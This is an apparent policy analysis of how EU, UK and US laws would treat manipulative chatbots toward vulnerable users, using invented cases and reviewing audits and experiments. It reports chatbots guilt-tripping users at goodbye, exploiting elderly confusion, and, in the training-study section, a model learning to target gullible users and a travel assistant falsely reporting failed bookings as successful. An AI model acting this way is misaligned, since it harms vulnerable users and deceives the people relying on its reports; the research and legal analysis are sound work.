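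Critics have long argued that the law assumes the average consumer is cleverer than real people are. In November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice partly accepted this criticism in *Compass Banca*, a case about an Italian bank that sold insurance alongside personal loans. It held that even a reasonably careful consumer may have cognitive biases, and that courts may consider these if they are shown to be likely to materially distort such a consumer's behaviour. Busch and colleagues think this makes the test flexible enough, and would only add the ruling to the recitals of the new law. In its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks legislators to update the definition itself. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, warned that redefining the average consumer would create "vague standards".

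The vulnerable consumer test is an exception to the normal rule. Under Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court takes the viewpoint of an average member of a vulnerable group if three conditions hold:

- the practice is likely to distort materially the economic behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group";
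- the group is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity";
- the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this.

Ondrejová notes that the trader need not have intended to reach the group. She also shows that the first condition is hard to apply, since an advertisement for chocolate with cartoon characters might be aimed at children or at anyone who likes chocolate. The word "only" is even harder to apply to a chatbot that finds a different weakness in each user, because the people it influences may have nothing in common except that they use it.

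The test changes only the viewpoint from which a trader's conduct is judged. It does not forbid traders from targeting vulnerable people or impose extra duties on those who do, and Helberger and colleagues call its practical role "extremely limited". It works much like the US Federal Trade Commission's practice of judging an advertisement from the viewpoint of the audience it targets.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would revise the list in Article 5(3) to cover disability, age and credulity, and would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to cloud the consumer's judgment. The current directive uses that phrase in its rules on aggressive practices to describe something a trader may not exploit. The proposal would also use it to decide whose perspective a practice is judged from.

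The widow probably benefits most, because few misfortunes impair judgment as plainly as a recent death. Lonely people are more likely to qualify than under the AI Act, whose guidelines exclude loneliness, but they would have to show that loneliness impaired their judgment. The surgeon might qualify if he gambles compulsively, but not because of the late hour. Replacing "infirmity" with "disability" could exclude someone with a short illness, unless the illness counts as a misfortune.

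Poverty fits the new wording imperfectly. A mother who takes an expensive loan because her fridge has broken may fully understand the terms and have sound judgment. She accepts them because she lacks alternatives, like Locke's sea captain buying his anchor.

Before the proposal, the European Commission had described the old list as non-exhaustive. Its 2016 definition of vulnerable consumers included people at higher risk because of their "market environment". The proposed wording covers misfortunes but does not mention market environment, so it is closer to a situational account of vulnerability than to the digital one. If legislators also keep the requirement of an identifiable group, a court will have to decide whether people who have recently suffered a misfortune form one.

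Business Companion's *Types of vulnerability*, British guidance for traders, goes further by stating that all consumers can be situationally vulnerable. It lists low income, illness, loneliness and social isolation among the causes.

### Adults in American law

US child safety law barely covers older, disabled or poor users. An 80-year-old man with early dementia mostly gets the same notice as other adults, that he is talking to a machine, and he may forget it before the conversation ends.

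The age limits also treat everyone below them alike. A 16-year-old with a severe learning disability gets the same protection as the 17-year-old with the online business, except under the House package, which doesn't cover 17-year-olds. The FTC can use Section 5 of the FTC Act against exploitation of adults, but only case by case. Laws on elder abuse, disability discrimination and fair lending cover parts of the problem, though legislators did not write them with chatbots in mind.

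One reason to concentrate on children is that American courts accept more restrictions for their sake. Another is that many disabled and older people would resent a law that presumed they could not choose their own software. The second is an objection to restricting access, but a much weaker objection to a rule that a chatbot may not simulate distress when a user of any age tries to leave.

### What counts as knowing

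Suppose a 15-year-old girl joins a companion app and says she is 19. In her second week, she tells the chatbot that her geometry teacher confiscated her phone. Does the company know that she is a child?

California's SB 243 gives its extra protections only to users the company knows are minors. If a user reveals their age in a message to a chatbot, the company may not have actual knowledge of it, because no employee has read the message and courts have yet to settle whether a company knows what its model has processed. This standard rewards companies for not finding out. A company that builds a tool to flag likely children takes on legal duties each time the tool correctly identifies one, while a competitor that never checks can truthfully say it did not know.

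Constructive knowledge means that the law treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable company would have found out. California's 2022 design code applied this standard to harm with the words "has reason to know", and the foreseeability condition in EU consumer law works similarly. The remark about the geometry teacher would count for more under this standard, especially alongside others like it. Because ignorance is no longer a defence, companies have a reason to look for signs of vulnerability. But they do not know how hard they must look, and a nervous company may scan everything.

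The UK Children's Code covers services that children are likely to access. A company can establish this from audience research, without determining whether a particular user is a child. It can then give all users child-safe settings instead of checking their ages. Companies may be tempted to understate their child audience, for instance by declaring a product adults-only while its cartoon characters attract 13-year-olds.

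The Digital Fairness Act's standard of "reasonable certainty" is demanding. Companies are exempt from collecting more data to meet it, which protects privacy but also lets them remain uncertain on purpose. This exemption may matter less for chatbots than companies hope, because users volunteer so much information. If a customer has written that her husband died last week, the trader already holds that information, and a regulator could argue that reading it requires no additional data.

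The EU KIDS Act would reverse the incentive for chatbot providers to avoid learning users' ages. Every user would count as a minor by default, so a provider that didn't know a user was an adult would have to withhold features that adults want. This approach would give companies the strongest reason to check ages, but it would also subject the most adults to those checks.

### How well age assurance works

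Age assurance covers several methods. A company can ask users for their birth date, but this stops only children who answer truthfully. It can check an identity document or a bank card, but many 12-year-olds and some adults have neither. Software can also estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from behaviour such as vocabulary, hours of use and mentions of school.

Software that estimates age from faces is least reliable at telling minors from adults near the age of 18, where legal compliance depends on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the average error on the same set of photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 3.1 years means that the software would mistake about 40% of people who have just turned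 17 for adults, and about 10% of those who have just turned 13. Software has improved since, but even with an average error of one year, it would still mistake about a fifth of people who have just turned 17 for adults.

A company can add a safety margin by accepting only faces that look at least 25. At the 2024 error rate, about 2% of 17-year-olds would still pass. But about 90% of 20-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age another way, probably with a document, so much of the loss of privacy would fall on young adults.

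Collecting identity documents to check users' ages puts their privacy at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal against age decisions. It is safer for an independent service to check the document, delete it and tell the chatbot company only whether the user is over 18. Inferring age from users' behaviour requires no document, but the company must keep analysing what everyone writes, including adults discussing their marriages.

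### The Replika fine

Regulators can act against a company that prefers not to know who its users are. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companion app Replika to suspend its service in Italy, citing risks to children. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in May that the Garante had fined the developer, Luka, €5 million.

Luka said that it excluded minors from the service, but until 2 February 2023 it did not check users' ages at registration or during use. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, the company also had not assessed the risks of processing minors' data and had no safeguards for vulnerable users. Luka's privacy policy was available only in English and did not say how long the company kept data. The authority also found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for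 using people's data. Luka introduced age checks after the suspension, but technical tests still showed deficiencies, according to Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*.

The Garante did not have to prove that Luka knew about any particular child. Data protection law required the company to design its service with foreseeable users in mind, and a sentence in the terms of service was not enough to meet that duty. But because the fine was for data protection breaches, it does not establish that Replika manipulated anyone, and it would do little to support a claim by an adult whom the chatbot had made dependent.

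### Does protecting vulnerable people require profiling them?

*The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by CIPL, a privacy think tank with corporate members, warns that broad protection could backfire. It appeared six months before the Commission's proposal. Vulnerability changes over time, as when someone recovers from an illness, loses a job or starts gambling again. A company that must not exploit vulnerable people may therefore feel obliged to monitor everyone's health, finances and mood to identify them. The result would be a regularly updated list of people at their weakest moments, which an unscrupulous marketing department could use to target them. CIPL adds that companies might avoid privacy-enhancing technologies, because these would make it harder to check who is vulnerable.

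Helberger and colleagues argue that a company makes a person potentially vulnerable merely by holding a profile of what persuades them, even if it has not yet used that profile. A new owner or poor financial results could change how the company uses it.

The paradox is real for rules that depend on who the user is. A ban on charging vulnerable customers more requires somebody to identify them. An independent service can certify that a user is over 18, but no service certifies that a user is grieving, and few grieving people would want to prove it to an app. A rule about conduct avoids this problem. If a chatbot may not plead with anybody who says goodbye, its provider does not need to know who is lonely. CIPL also prefers to define and prohibit unfair practices, as do Albert, Sax and Helberger. Their *Digital Fairness Act* calls for bans on manipulative and addictive design that protect users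 regardless of age. However, CIPL wants enforcement to target demonstrable harm, whereas Albert and colleagues would make traders show that their designs do not exploit vulnerability.

The paradox is weaker when the company already has the data. The casino could use its existing record of the surgeon's Thursdays, which it collected for other purposes, to stop sending him free bets after heavy losses. Likewise, when a user tells a chatbot that she wants to die, the chatbot has already read the message, and the provider would not help her by ignoring it to protect her privacy. The law can let a company use signs of distress to make its system more careful but forbid it to use them to sell, set prices or prolong a conversation. A regulator would need to inspect the company's internal systems to check compliance, because the same prediction that a user is about to break down can trigger either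 a helpline number or a discount.

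## How would each law judge the same chatbot?

Three invented cases make these laws easier to compare.

- **Case A.** A girl of 15 talks to a companion app every evening, and the company knows her age. Its designers made the app answer goodbyes with guilt, so it tells her that it will be alone all night and that it thought she cared. After four months she sleeps two hours less on school nights and has stopped seeing her friends.
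- **Case B.** A man of 78 asks an insurer's online sales assistant about home cover. He types slowly, repeats questions and muddles dates. The insurer built the assistant to treat such typing as a sign of old age and to offer these customers its most expensive policy. He buys it for €1,400 a year, more than his monthly pension, although he already has cover for the same risks.
- **Case C.** A man of 40 lives alone and has felt hopeless since his divorce last winter, but he has no diagnosis. Every night he tells a general-purpose chatbot that nothing will improve, and it agrees. Nobody designed it to do so. It learned in training that users rate agreement highly. He cancels an appointment with his doctor and gets worse.

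Suppose that all three products are available in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, that Washington State's law is in force, and that the pending proposals and bills pass as drafted.

### Case A: guilt at bedtime

The girl is young enough to be covered by every law that protects minors, and the company cannot claim it didn't know her age. None of these laws requires proof that the company meant to harm her. They differ mainly in what counts as a violation by the app.

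The answer is clearest under Washington's law. Its list of techniques includes simulating guilt or distress when a minor wants to stop, so one evening's transcript would be strong evidence of a breach. The Youth AI Privacy Act's ban on soliciting engagement would probably cover the same messages. Under the GUARD Act, the company would break the law by giving her access at all, so the goodbye messages would hardly matter. New York and California would allow the app to continue as long as it gave the required reminders. The Kids Online Safety Act probably would not apply, since it does not cover standalone companions.

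Under the EU KIDS Act, a regulator would have to show that the design was likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Roeingh gives a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves as an example of use turning into reliance, so a breach looks likely. The first document to request would be the risk assessment that the company must complete before release.

The UK code covers the same conduct less directly. Its standard on nudges applies only to privacy choices. The Information Commissioner's Office could argue instead that the app makes detrimental use of the girl's data by using her messages to choose the reproach most likely to work on her, but that argument is untested. It could more easily argue that a company that planned to make users feel guilty, and kept that feature, can hardly have properly assessed and reduced the risks to children.

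The AI Act requires the most evidence about the girl herself. She stays online when she would otherwise have gone to bed, and point (b) of Article 5 does not require proof that the app impaired her judgment. Four months of short nights and lost friendships should count as significant harm to a child. The company will reply that teenagers sleep badly for many reasons. But if the app sends pleading messages on only some nights, a regulator could use the logs to compare how long she stays after saying goodbye with and without them. This would be good evidence of whether the app keeps her up late, but rather weak evidence of whether it made her lose friends.

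Consumer law fits less well. The Commission's explanatory memorandum to the Digital Fairness Act says that the new rules, including those on dark patterns and addictive design, apply to a practice only to the extent that it is a commercial practice towards consumers. Making a user feel guilty at bedtime may not qualify as one.

For the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), deception is a weak argument, since a reasonable 15-year-old probably knows that an app does not get lonely. The argument would be much stronger if the app claimed to be a person, as some do. In November 2026, Phillips (*The Ticker Tape*) asked several companion chatbots whether they were human, and characters on Character.AI and Nastia said they were. Without such a claim, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. The company would respond that she could have closed the app and that companions have benefits. *Ethical and Legal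 complexities of regulating companion chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys) mentions reported benefits for loneliness and mental health, alongside suicides and other serious harms allegedly linked to these products. The FTC would do best to challenge only the chatbot's use of guilt.

Published analyses support caution about the European results. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, find that the EU has no specific framework for AI companions, though the AI Act and other laws may apply. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which draws on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, also finds gaps in EU law. It traces the risk to memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability, none of which Article 5 names. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold for Article 5 high and parts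 of it very subjective. The strongest conclusion for case A under the AI Act is therefore "probably breached".

### Case B: the policy he did not need

The man's age brings him within point (b) of Article 5, and his confusion is the kind of reduced capacity the guidelines describe. The Future of Privacy Forum cites two examples from the guidelines that are close to his situation. In one, an AI system targets older people with deceptive personalised offers. In the other, a therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

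The insurer built the assistant to find older customers by their slow typing, so it could not convincingly argue that slow typing is a poor clue to age, even though the Commission considers a phone model too loose a clue to poverty. The assistant will also pick out the wrong people. A man of 45 typing with a broken wrist might get the same offer, but point (b) would not protect him, because he is neither old nor disabled in the legal sense.

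The main uncertainty is whether the harm is significant. A court would probably find that it is, since €1,400 is a serious loss for someone who lives on less than that a month. The rest is unusually easy to prove, because the chat, the price and the duplicate policy are all on file. If the insurer bought the assistant from a software company, both may be held responsible, the insurer as deployer and the software company as provider.

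The Digital Fairness Act would not require significant harm. The man makes a purchase, so his economic behaviour is indisputably at stake. A court could judge the offer from the viewpoint of an average older customer if the insurer could have foreseen its effect on that group. The insurer's own software had identified him as a member of the group. If the assistant told him that he needed the policy, the practice was also misleading.

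The proposal's more specific rules help him less. Article 13 covers personalised prices, but he paid the normal price for the wrong product. Article 12 covers targeted advertising. It might apply if the assistant had recorded him as cognitively impaired, which is health data, and if an offer in a chat counts as an advertisement. A record that he is probably old would not be enough. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents and personalised prices among the subjects on which the proposal still needs scrutiny.

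Existing EU law on insurance sales also requires any policy a seller proposes to be consistent with the customer's demands and needs, which may be the simplest ground for a complaint. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would keep the current derogations for financial services. The wider package would remove a separate rule on distance contracts for financial services, on the view that the general ban on deceptive design makes it redundant.

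In the United States, the facts would support a strong FTC case because the assistant singles out a susceptible group, the loss is financial, and a confused customer cannot easily avoid it. But under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, the FTC Act applies to the business of insurance only where state law does not regulate it. States regulate insurance sales extensively, so the case would probably go to a state insurance regulator. The child safety laws do not apply because the man is 78, and the companion laws do not cover sales and customer service bots.

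### Case C: a chatbot that agrees with despair

The first question is who each law protects, and most of the laws do not protect this man. He is an adult, so the UK code and the American rules on manipulation do not apply to him. Point (b) of the AI Act does not cover loneliness and probably does not cover a few months of low mood, though years of depression might count as a disability.

A breach of point (a) is possible but doubtful. The provision protects everyone, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as extending to vulnerabilities outside the list in point (b). But it requires a manipulative or deceptive technique, and agreeing with someone is not obviously a technique. A regulator could draw on one of the guidelines' examples of lawful practice, in which a music service detects its users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much exposure to depressing ones. If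 that precaution helps make the service acceptable, a chatbot that matches a user's despair every night without any limit is harder to defend. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot's agreement, and not the divorce, led the user to cancel his appointment.

Under the EU KIDS Act, the provider would have to treat the man as a minor if he never proved his age. Even then, Article 14 probably would not cover a chatbot agreeing that life is hopeless, because that is a different fault from simulating a relationship.

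He buys nothing, so the Digital Fairness Act is unlikely to help him unless the chatbot also steers him towards a paid plan. Data protection law might help, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires fairness towards adults as well as children. The Forum explains that fairness rules out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unexpected or misleading. A regulator could argue that using a man's confessions of despair to produce more despair is detrimental to him, though this would be an ambitious case.

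The FTC could point to his cancelled appointment and worse health as a tangible injury. It would struggle to show that he could not have avoided the injury, and that a chatbot useful to millions does more harm than good. It would have a better case if the company had made a false claim about the product's safety. State attorneys general are already testing related arguments against general chatbots. Phillips reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, much as Kentucky did in its suit against Character.AI, that the company had subjected residents to an uncontrolled experiment without adequate safety measures.

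State companion laws would do little for the man even where they cover a general chatbot, because he needs more than reminders and has not expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes a similar gap in coverage in a British debate. A rule limited to features "specifically designed" for sexual interaction may leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though people use them for companionship. The article also argues that sycophancy and simulated emotion create more dependence than sexual content does, and that general-purpose assistants also have both traits.

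### The outcomes

| Law | A: girl of 15 | B: man of 78 | C: man of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably breached; causation is the weak point | Probably breached; depends on the size of the loss | Doubtful |
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Probably breached | Does not apply | Probably not breached, even if he counts as a minor by default |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Uncertain; staying online may not be economic behaviour | Probably breached | Probably not breached |
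| UK Children's Code | Probably breached, mainly over the risk assessment | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Uncertain | Strong facts, but state insurance law probably displaces it | Doubtful |
| Washington HB 2225 | Breached, unless the company took reasonable measures | Does not apply | Notice only |
| New York and California companion laws | Lawful with reminders | Do not apply | Lawful with reminders, where they apply |
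| GUARD Act (bill) | Breached by giving her access | Does not apply | Notice only |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (bill) | Probably breached | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### If the girl is 18

When the girl turns eighteen, she loses the protection of the UK code, Washington's list of techniques and both federal bills, although the app's messages haven't changed. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to switch to point (a) and show that the guilt appreciably impaired her ability to decide. The guidelines' example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent would help the regulator's case, but success would be uncertain rather than probable. The EU KIDS Act would protect her until the company verified her age. Her protection under consumer law and the FTC Act would barely change, because neither has a fixed age limit.

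### If the harm is mild

Suppose the girl loses half an hour's sleep once a week, and the man of 78 overpays by €40. The AI Act would no longer prohibit either practice, since neither loss is significant. Washington's law still applies to case A because it doesn't require harm. The EU KIDS Act does too, because its test is the design's likely effect on minors generally. The Digital Fairness Act still covers the €40 overpayment if the assistant's offer was likely to change the decision to buy the policy. The FTC would have a weak unfairness case over a few late nights.

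### If the behaviour came from training

In case A this changes little, because the AI Act, the EU KIDS Act and Washington's law can all apply to behaviour that nobody designed. The company would have fewer embarrassing design documents and could argue that it could not have known about the behaviour, but that argument gets weaker as the logs accumulate.

The result in Case B is less stable. Suppose the insurer only rewarded the assistant for sales, and the assistant discovered that hesitant typists accept expensive policies. Nobody targeted older people. The insurer would compare itself to the guidelines' example of a lender that never set out to treat unemployed applicants worse. A regulator could reply that this assistant actively uses confusion to sell, and that the guidelines cover goals a system acquires in training. The result under the AI Act becomes uncertain. The result under the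 Digital Fairness Act probably stays the same, because a trader who rewards a system for selling insurance can foresee that it will find customers who are easy to sell to.

The change matters most in case C, where it goes in the opposite direction. If the provider had chosen constant agreement because it kept lonely users talking, a regulator could call that choice a purposefully manipulative technique. A breach of point (a) would then be probable, even though the man would have read the same words.

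### If the company had tested and fixed most of it

Suppose that before launch the companion company found that its chatbot used guilt in 30 of every 100 goodbyes, and retrained the model until the number fell to 2. The company would now have a good defense under most of the laws. The UK regulator would see a real assessment and measures that worked. In Washington the company could argue that its measures were reasonable, and under the AI Act that the remaining guilt was incidental. Two goodbyes in a hundred may also be too few to make dependence likely under the EU KIDS Act. Under the GUARD Act, even the safer companion would still be unlawful for a 15-year-old.

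However, the average can hide repeated harm to the same children. If 500,000 minors say goodnight to the app each evening, 10,000 of them still get a guilt-inducing reply. Spread evenly, that is about one such reply per child every seven weeks. But if the retraining failed only for children who write about being lonely, the same 10,000 could get one every night. The girl in case A would then be no better off, and what happens to her would not be "incidental". A regulator should ask how the remaining failures are distributed before accepting the defence.

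Testing helps the insurer less under EU consumer law. Professional diligence matters under the general clause, so careful tests count in the insurer's favour, but they would not excuse falsely telling a particular customer that he needed a second policy.

### Which differences did anyone choose?

Some of these differences are defensible choices. The AI Act leaves the €40 loss to consumer law, and American legislators chose to concentrate on children. Any age limit will treat people just below it differently from people just above it.

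Other differences look accidental. Probably no one decided that a lonely adult should have more protection if he declines an age check. The FTC has trouble with case B because Congress passed a law in 1945 to leave insurance to the states, but the agency could pursue an identical assistant that sold extended warranties. UK law reaches the guilt in case A through the girl's data because Parliament put the code into a data protection statute. EU consumer law may not cover it because that law developed around purchases. In the United States, Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and no single legislature controls how they fit together.

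The outcome in case C is partly deliberate and partly accidental. The Commission deliberately left loneliness out of point (b). Legislators who wrote companion laws were mostly thinking of apps marketed as companions. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* gives a reason for this focus: these apps have more influence over minors and emotionally vulnerable people than generic chatbots do. That is a sensible place to start, but the man in case C used an ordinary assistant as a companion even though it wasn't marketed as one.

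Character.AI, used for entertainment, is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the Act's duties on risk management and human oversight do not apply to it. *Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act* suggests considering a new high-risk category for systems "designed to interact with users and significantly influence their judgement or emotional state". Providers would then have to manage the risk before anyone proved exploitation. The word "designed" might still exclude the chatbot in case C, since nobody designed it to influence the man's mood. A category based on foreseeable use would include it, but would also cover almost every other general-purpose chatbot, which legislators may well think too broad.

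## What have studies found about AI systems and vulnerable users?

The girl, the pensioner and the divorced man are invented, but researchers have tested real chatbots for some of the same behaviour. There is good evidence that some systems behave manipulatively, but this doesn't show that vulnerable people are more affected than others or that serious harm follows. The evidence for a greater effect on vulnerable people is thin, and the evidence of serious harm comes mostly from individual cases.

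### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot before saying goodbye. The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two coders judged whether each reply was manipulative. On five of the apps, they classed 374 of 1,000 replies as manipulative, the source of the study's headline figure of 37%. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The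 sixth app, Flourish, which its maker markets for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies in 200, so companion chatbots can operate without these tactics.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm. The coders agreed almost perfectly, but other people might not consider all of these replies manipulative, since a friendly host might also say "You're leaving already?" The audit also does not show where the behaviour came from. It could result from the company's instructions, from training or, on apps where users write the characters, from what another user wrote.

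De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
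|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Jessie needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept talking to the chatbot, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Participants may have felt little guilt because they had met the chatbot only fifteen minutes earlier. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself after it had repeatedly asked them to stay.

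In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, the promise of one more thing to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people read a short exchange, and those who saw the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it than those who saw a neutral goodbye. A regulator who relies on complaints would therefore hear little about the tactic that works best. Washington's law lists guilt and distress among its examples of manipulation, but not curiosity.

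The participants in these experiments were paid adults who had only just met the chatbot, and they stayed about a minute longer. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure later harm, and they suggest studying adolescents in future research. The girl in case A has been talking to her companion for four months. Its guilt messages might affect her much more than Jessie's affected the participants, or she might have learned to ignore them.

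Accounts from long-term users suggest that the messages can become more powerful. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe feeling responsible for their companion's emotional state. One user had to keep reassuring her companion that she loved it. When another user's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. People with such experiences may be more willing to take part, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

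Other work from 2026 found manipulation at times other than when users say goodbye. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five widely used companion apps, found substantial dark patterns and many features borrowed from games. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Models sometimes used manipulative tactics without being told to, and the effect on participants varied by topic. Testing a chatbot's health advice may therefore reveal little about whether it manipulates people when selling insurance.

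### Learning to single out susceptible users

A chatbot that begs everyone to stay treats all its users alike. The idea that training could teach a chatbot to pick out the susceptible ones comes largely from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their experiment worked like this:

1. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.
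2. They had it reply to simulated users, for instance as a therapist to someone tempted to take drugs again.
3. A second language model played the user and gave each reply a positive or negative rating, like a thumbs up or down.
4. An algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
5. They repeated the cycle with the adjusted chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

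At first, every simulated user in the therapy conversations approved of replies that encouraged the harmful plan. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

Williams and colleagues then made the users more realistic. Most now approved of sound advice, and as few as 2% still approved of harmful encouragement. The background notes on that 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot gave good advice to the majority and encouraged the minority to harm themselves, though nobody had told it to. It could earn the highest total rating only by telling the two groups apart, which the notes allowed it to do. The result held even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

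Such behaviour is easy to miss. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a one in three chance of finding none that involved a susceptible user.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding standard safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to change the therapy chatbot's behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it backfired with a travel assistant that had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When trained with the filter, the assistant stopped making that claim and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

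The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, including in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, but it does not show that any product on the market behaves this way. No real person took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies to support the view that current training on human feedback may reward manipulation. But no published study appears to have found a commercial chatbot manipulating a susceptible minority while treating everyone else well, so the evidence for that pattern still comes from simulations.

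### Researchers posing as children

In 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults use Character.AI for 50 hours through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation. Character.AI has since barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

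Tests like this are good evidence that a chatbot can behave harmfully towards an account it should treat as a child's. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens to real children, because the testers choose the characters and steer the conversation. Campaigners also decided what counted as harmful. The tests had no matching adult accounts, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots treated children differently or ignored their age, though either may break a law that protects minors.

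*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) compared the advertising shown on TikTok to accounts posing as minors and accounts posing as adults. It found differences too large for labelling errors to explain. The study covered only four topics, one location and ten days, and each simulated teenager had a single interest, unlike most real teenagers.

Researchers also use scripted characters to stand in for other vulnerable people. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with personas in conversations about self-harm, disordered eating and misogyny. This method exposes no vulnerable person to risk, but researchers can observe only what the chatbot does, not effects on users such as losing sleep or dropping friends.

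Real conversations between young people and AI systems are hard to obtain. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI logs from just 11 people aged 13 to 21. Asking parents is a poor substitute. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit posts by teenagers and parents, and found that emotional support was the use teenagers described most often and the one parents most often missed. Parents mentioned dependence nearly as often as teenagers did, because they can see signs of it, such as a child using a phone late at night.

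### Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

The best-known trial is a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. (A version of the paper from March 2025 reported some effects of voice and topic, which the revised version no longer does.)

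People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer had consistently worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and people who were already becoming lonelier may have used it more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related paper on the same trial, acknowledges that 28 days may be too short, that the main outcomes were self-reported and that no group went without a chatbot. The trial therefore cannot show whether using ChatGPT made the average participant more or less lonely. Four of the eleven researchers on the main paper worked for OpenAI.

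Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating a cause in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of a Llama model to increase or decrease its friendship-seeking behavior. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

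At first, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But attachment grew over the month. Participants felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among people with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting, which researchers also observe in addiction. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health, but the friendlier versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

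Moderately friendly models created the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already on the friendly side of the scale. A rule aimed only at the most effusive companions could therefore miss those that create more attachment. Giving the model access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is a small piece of evidence against the EU KIDS Act's assumption that memory strengthens users' bond with the AI, though the participants were adults.

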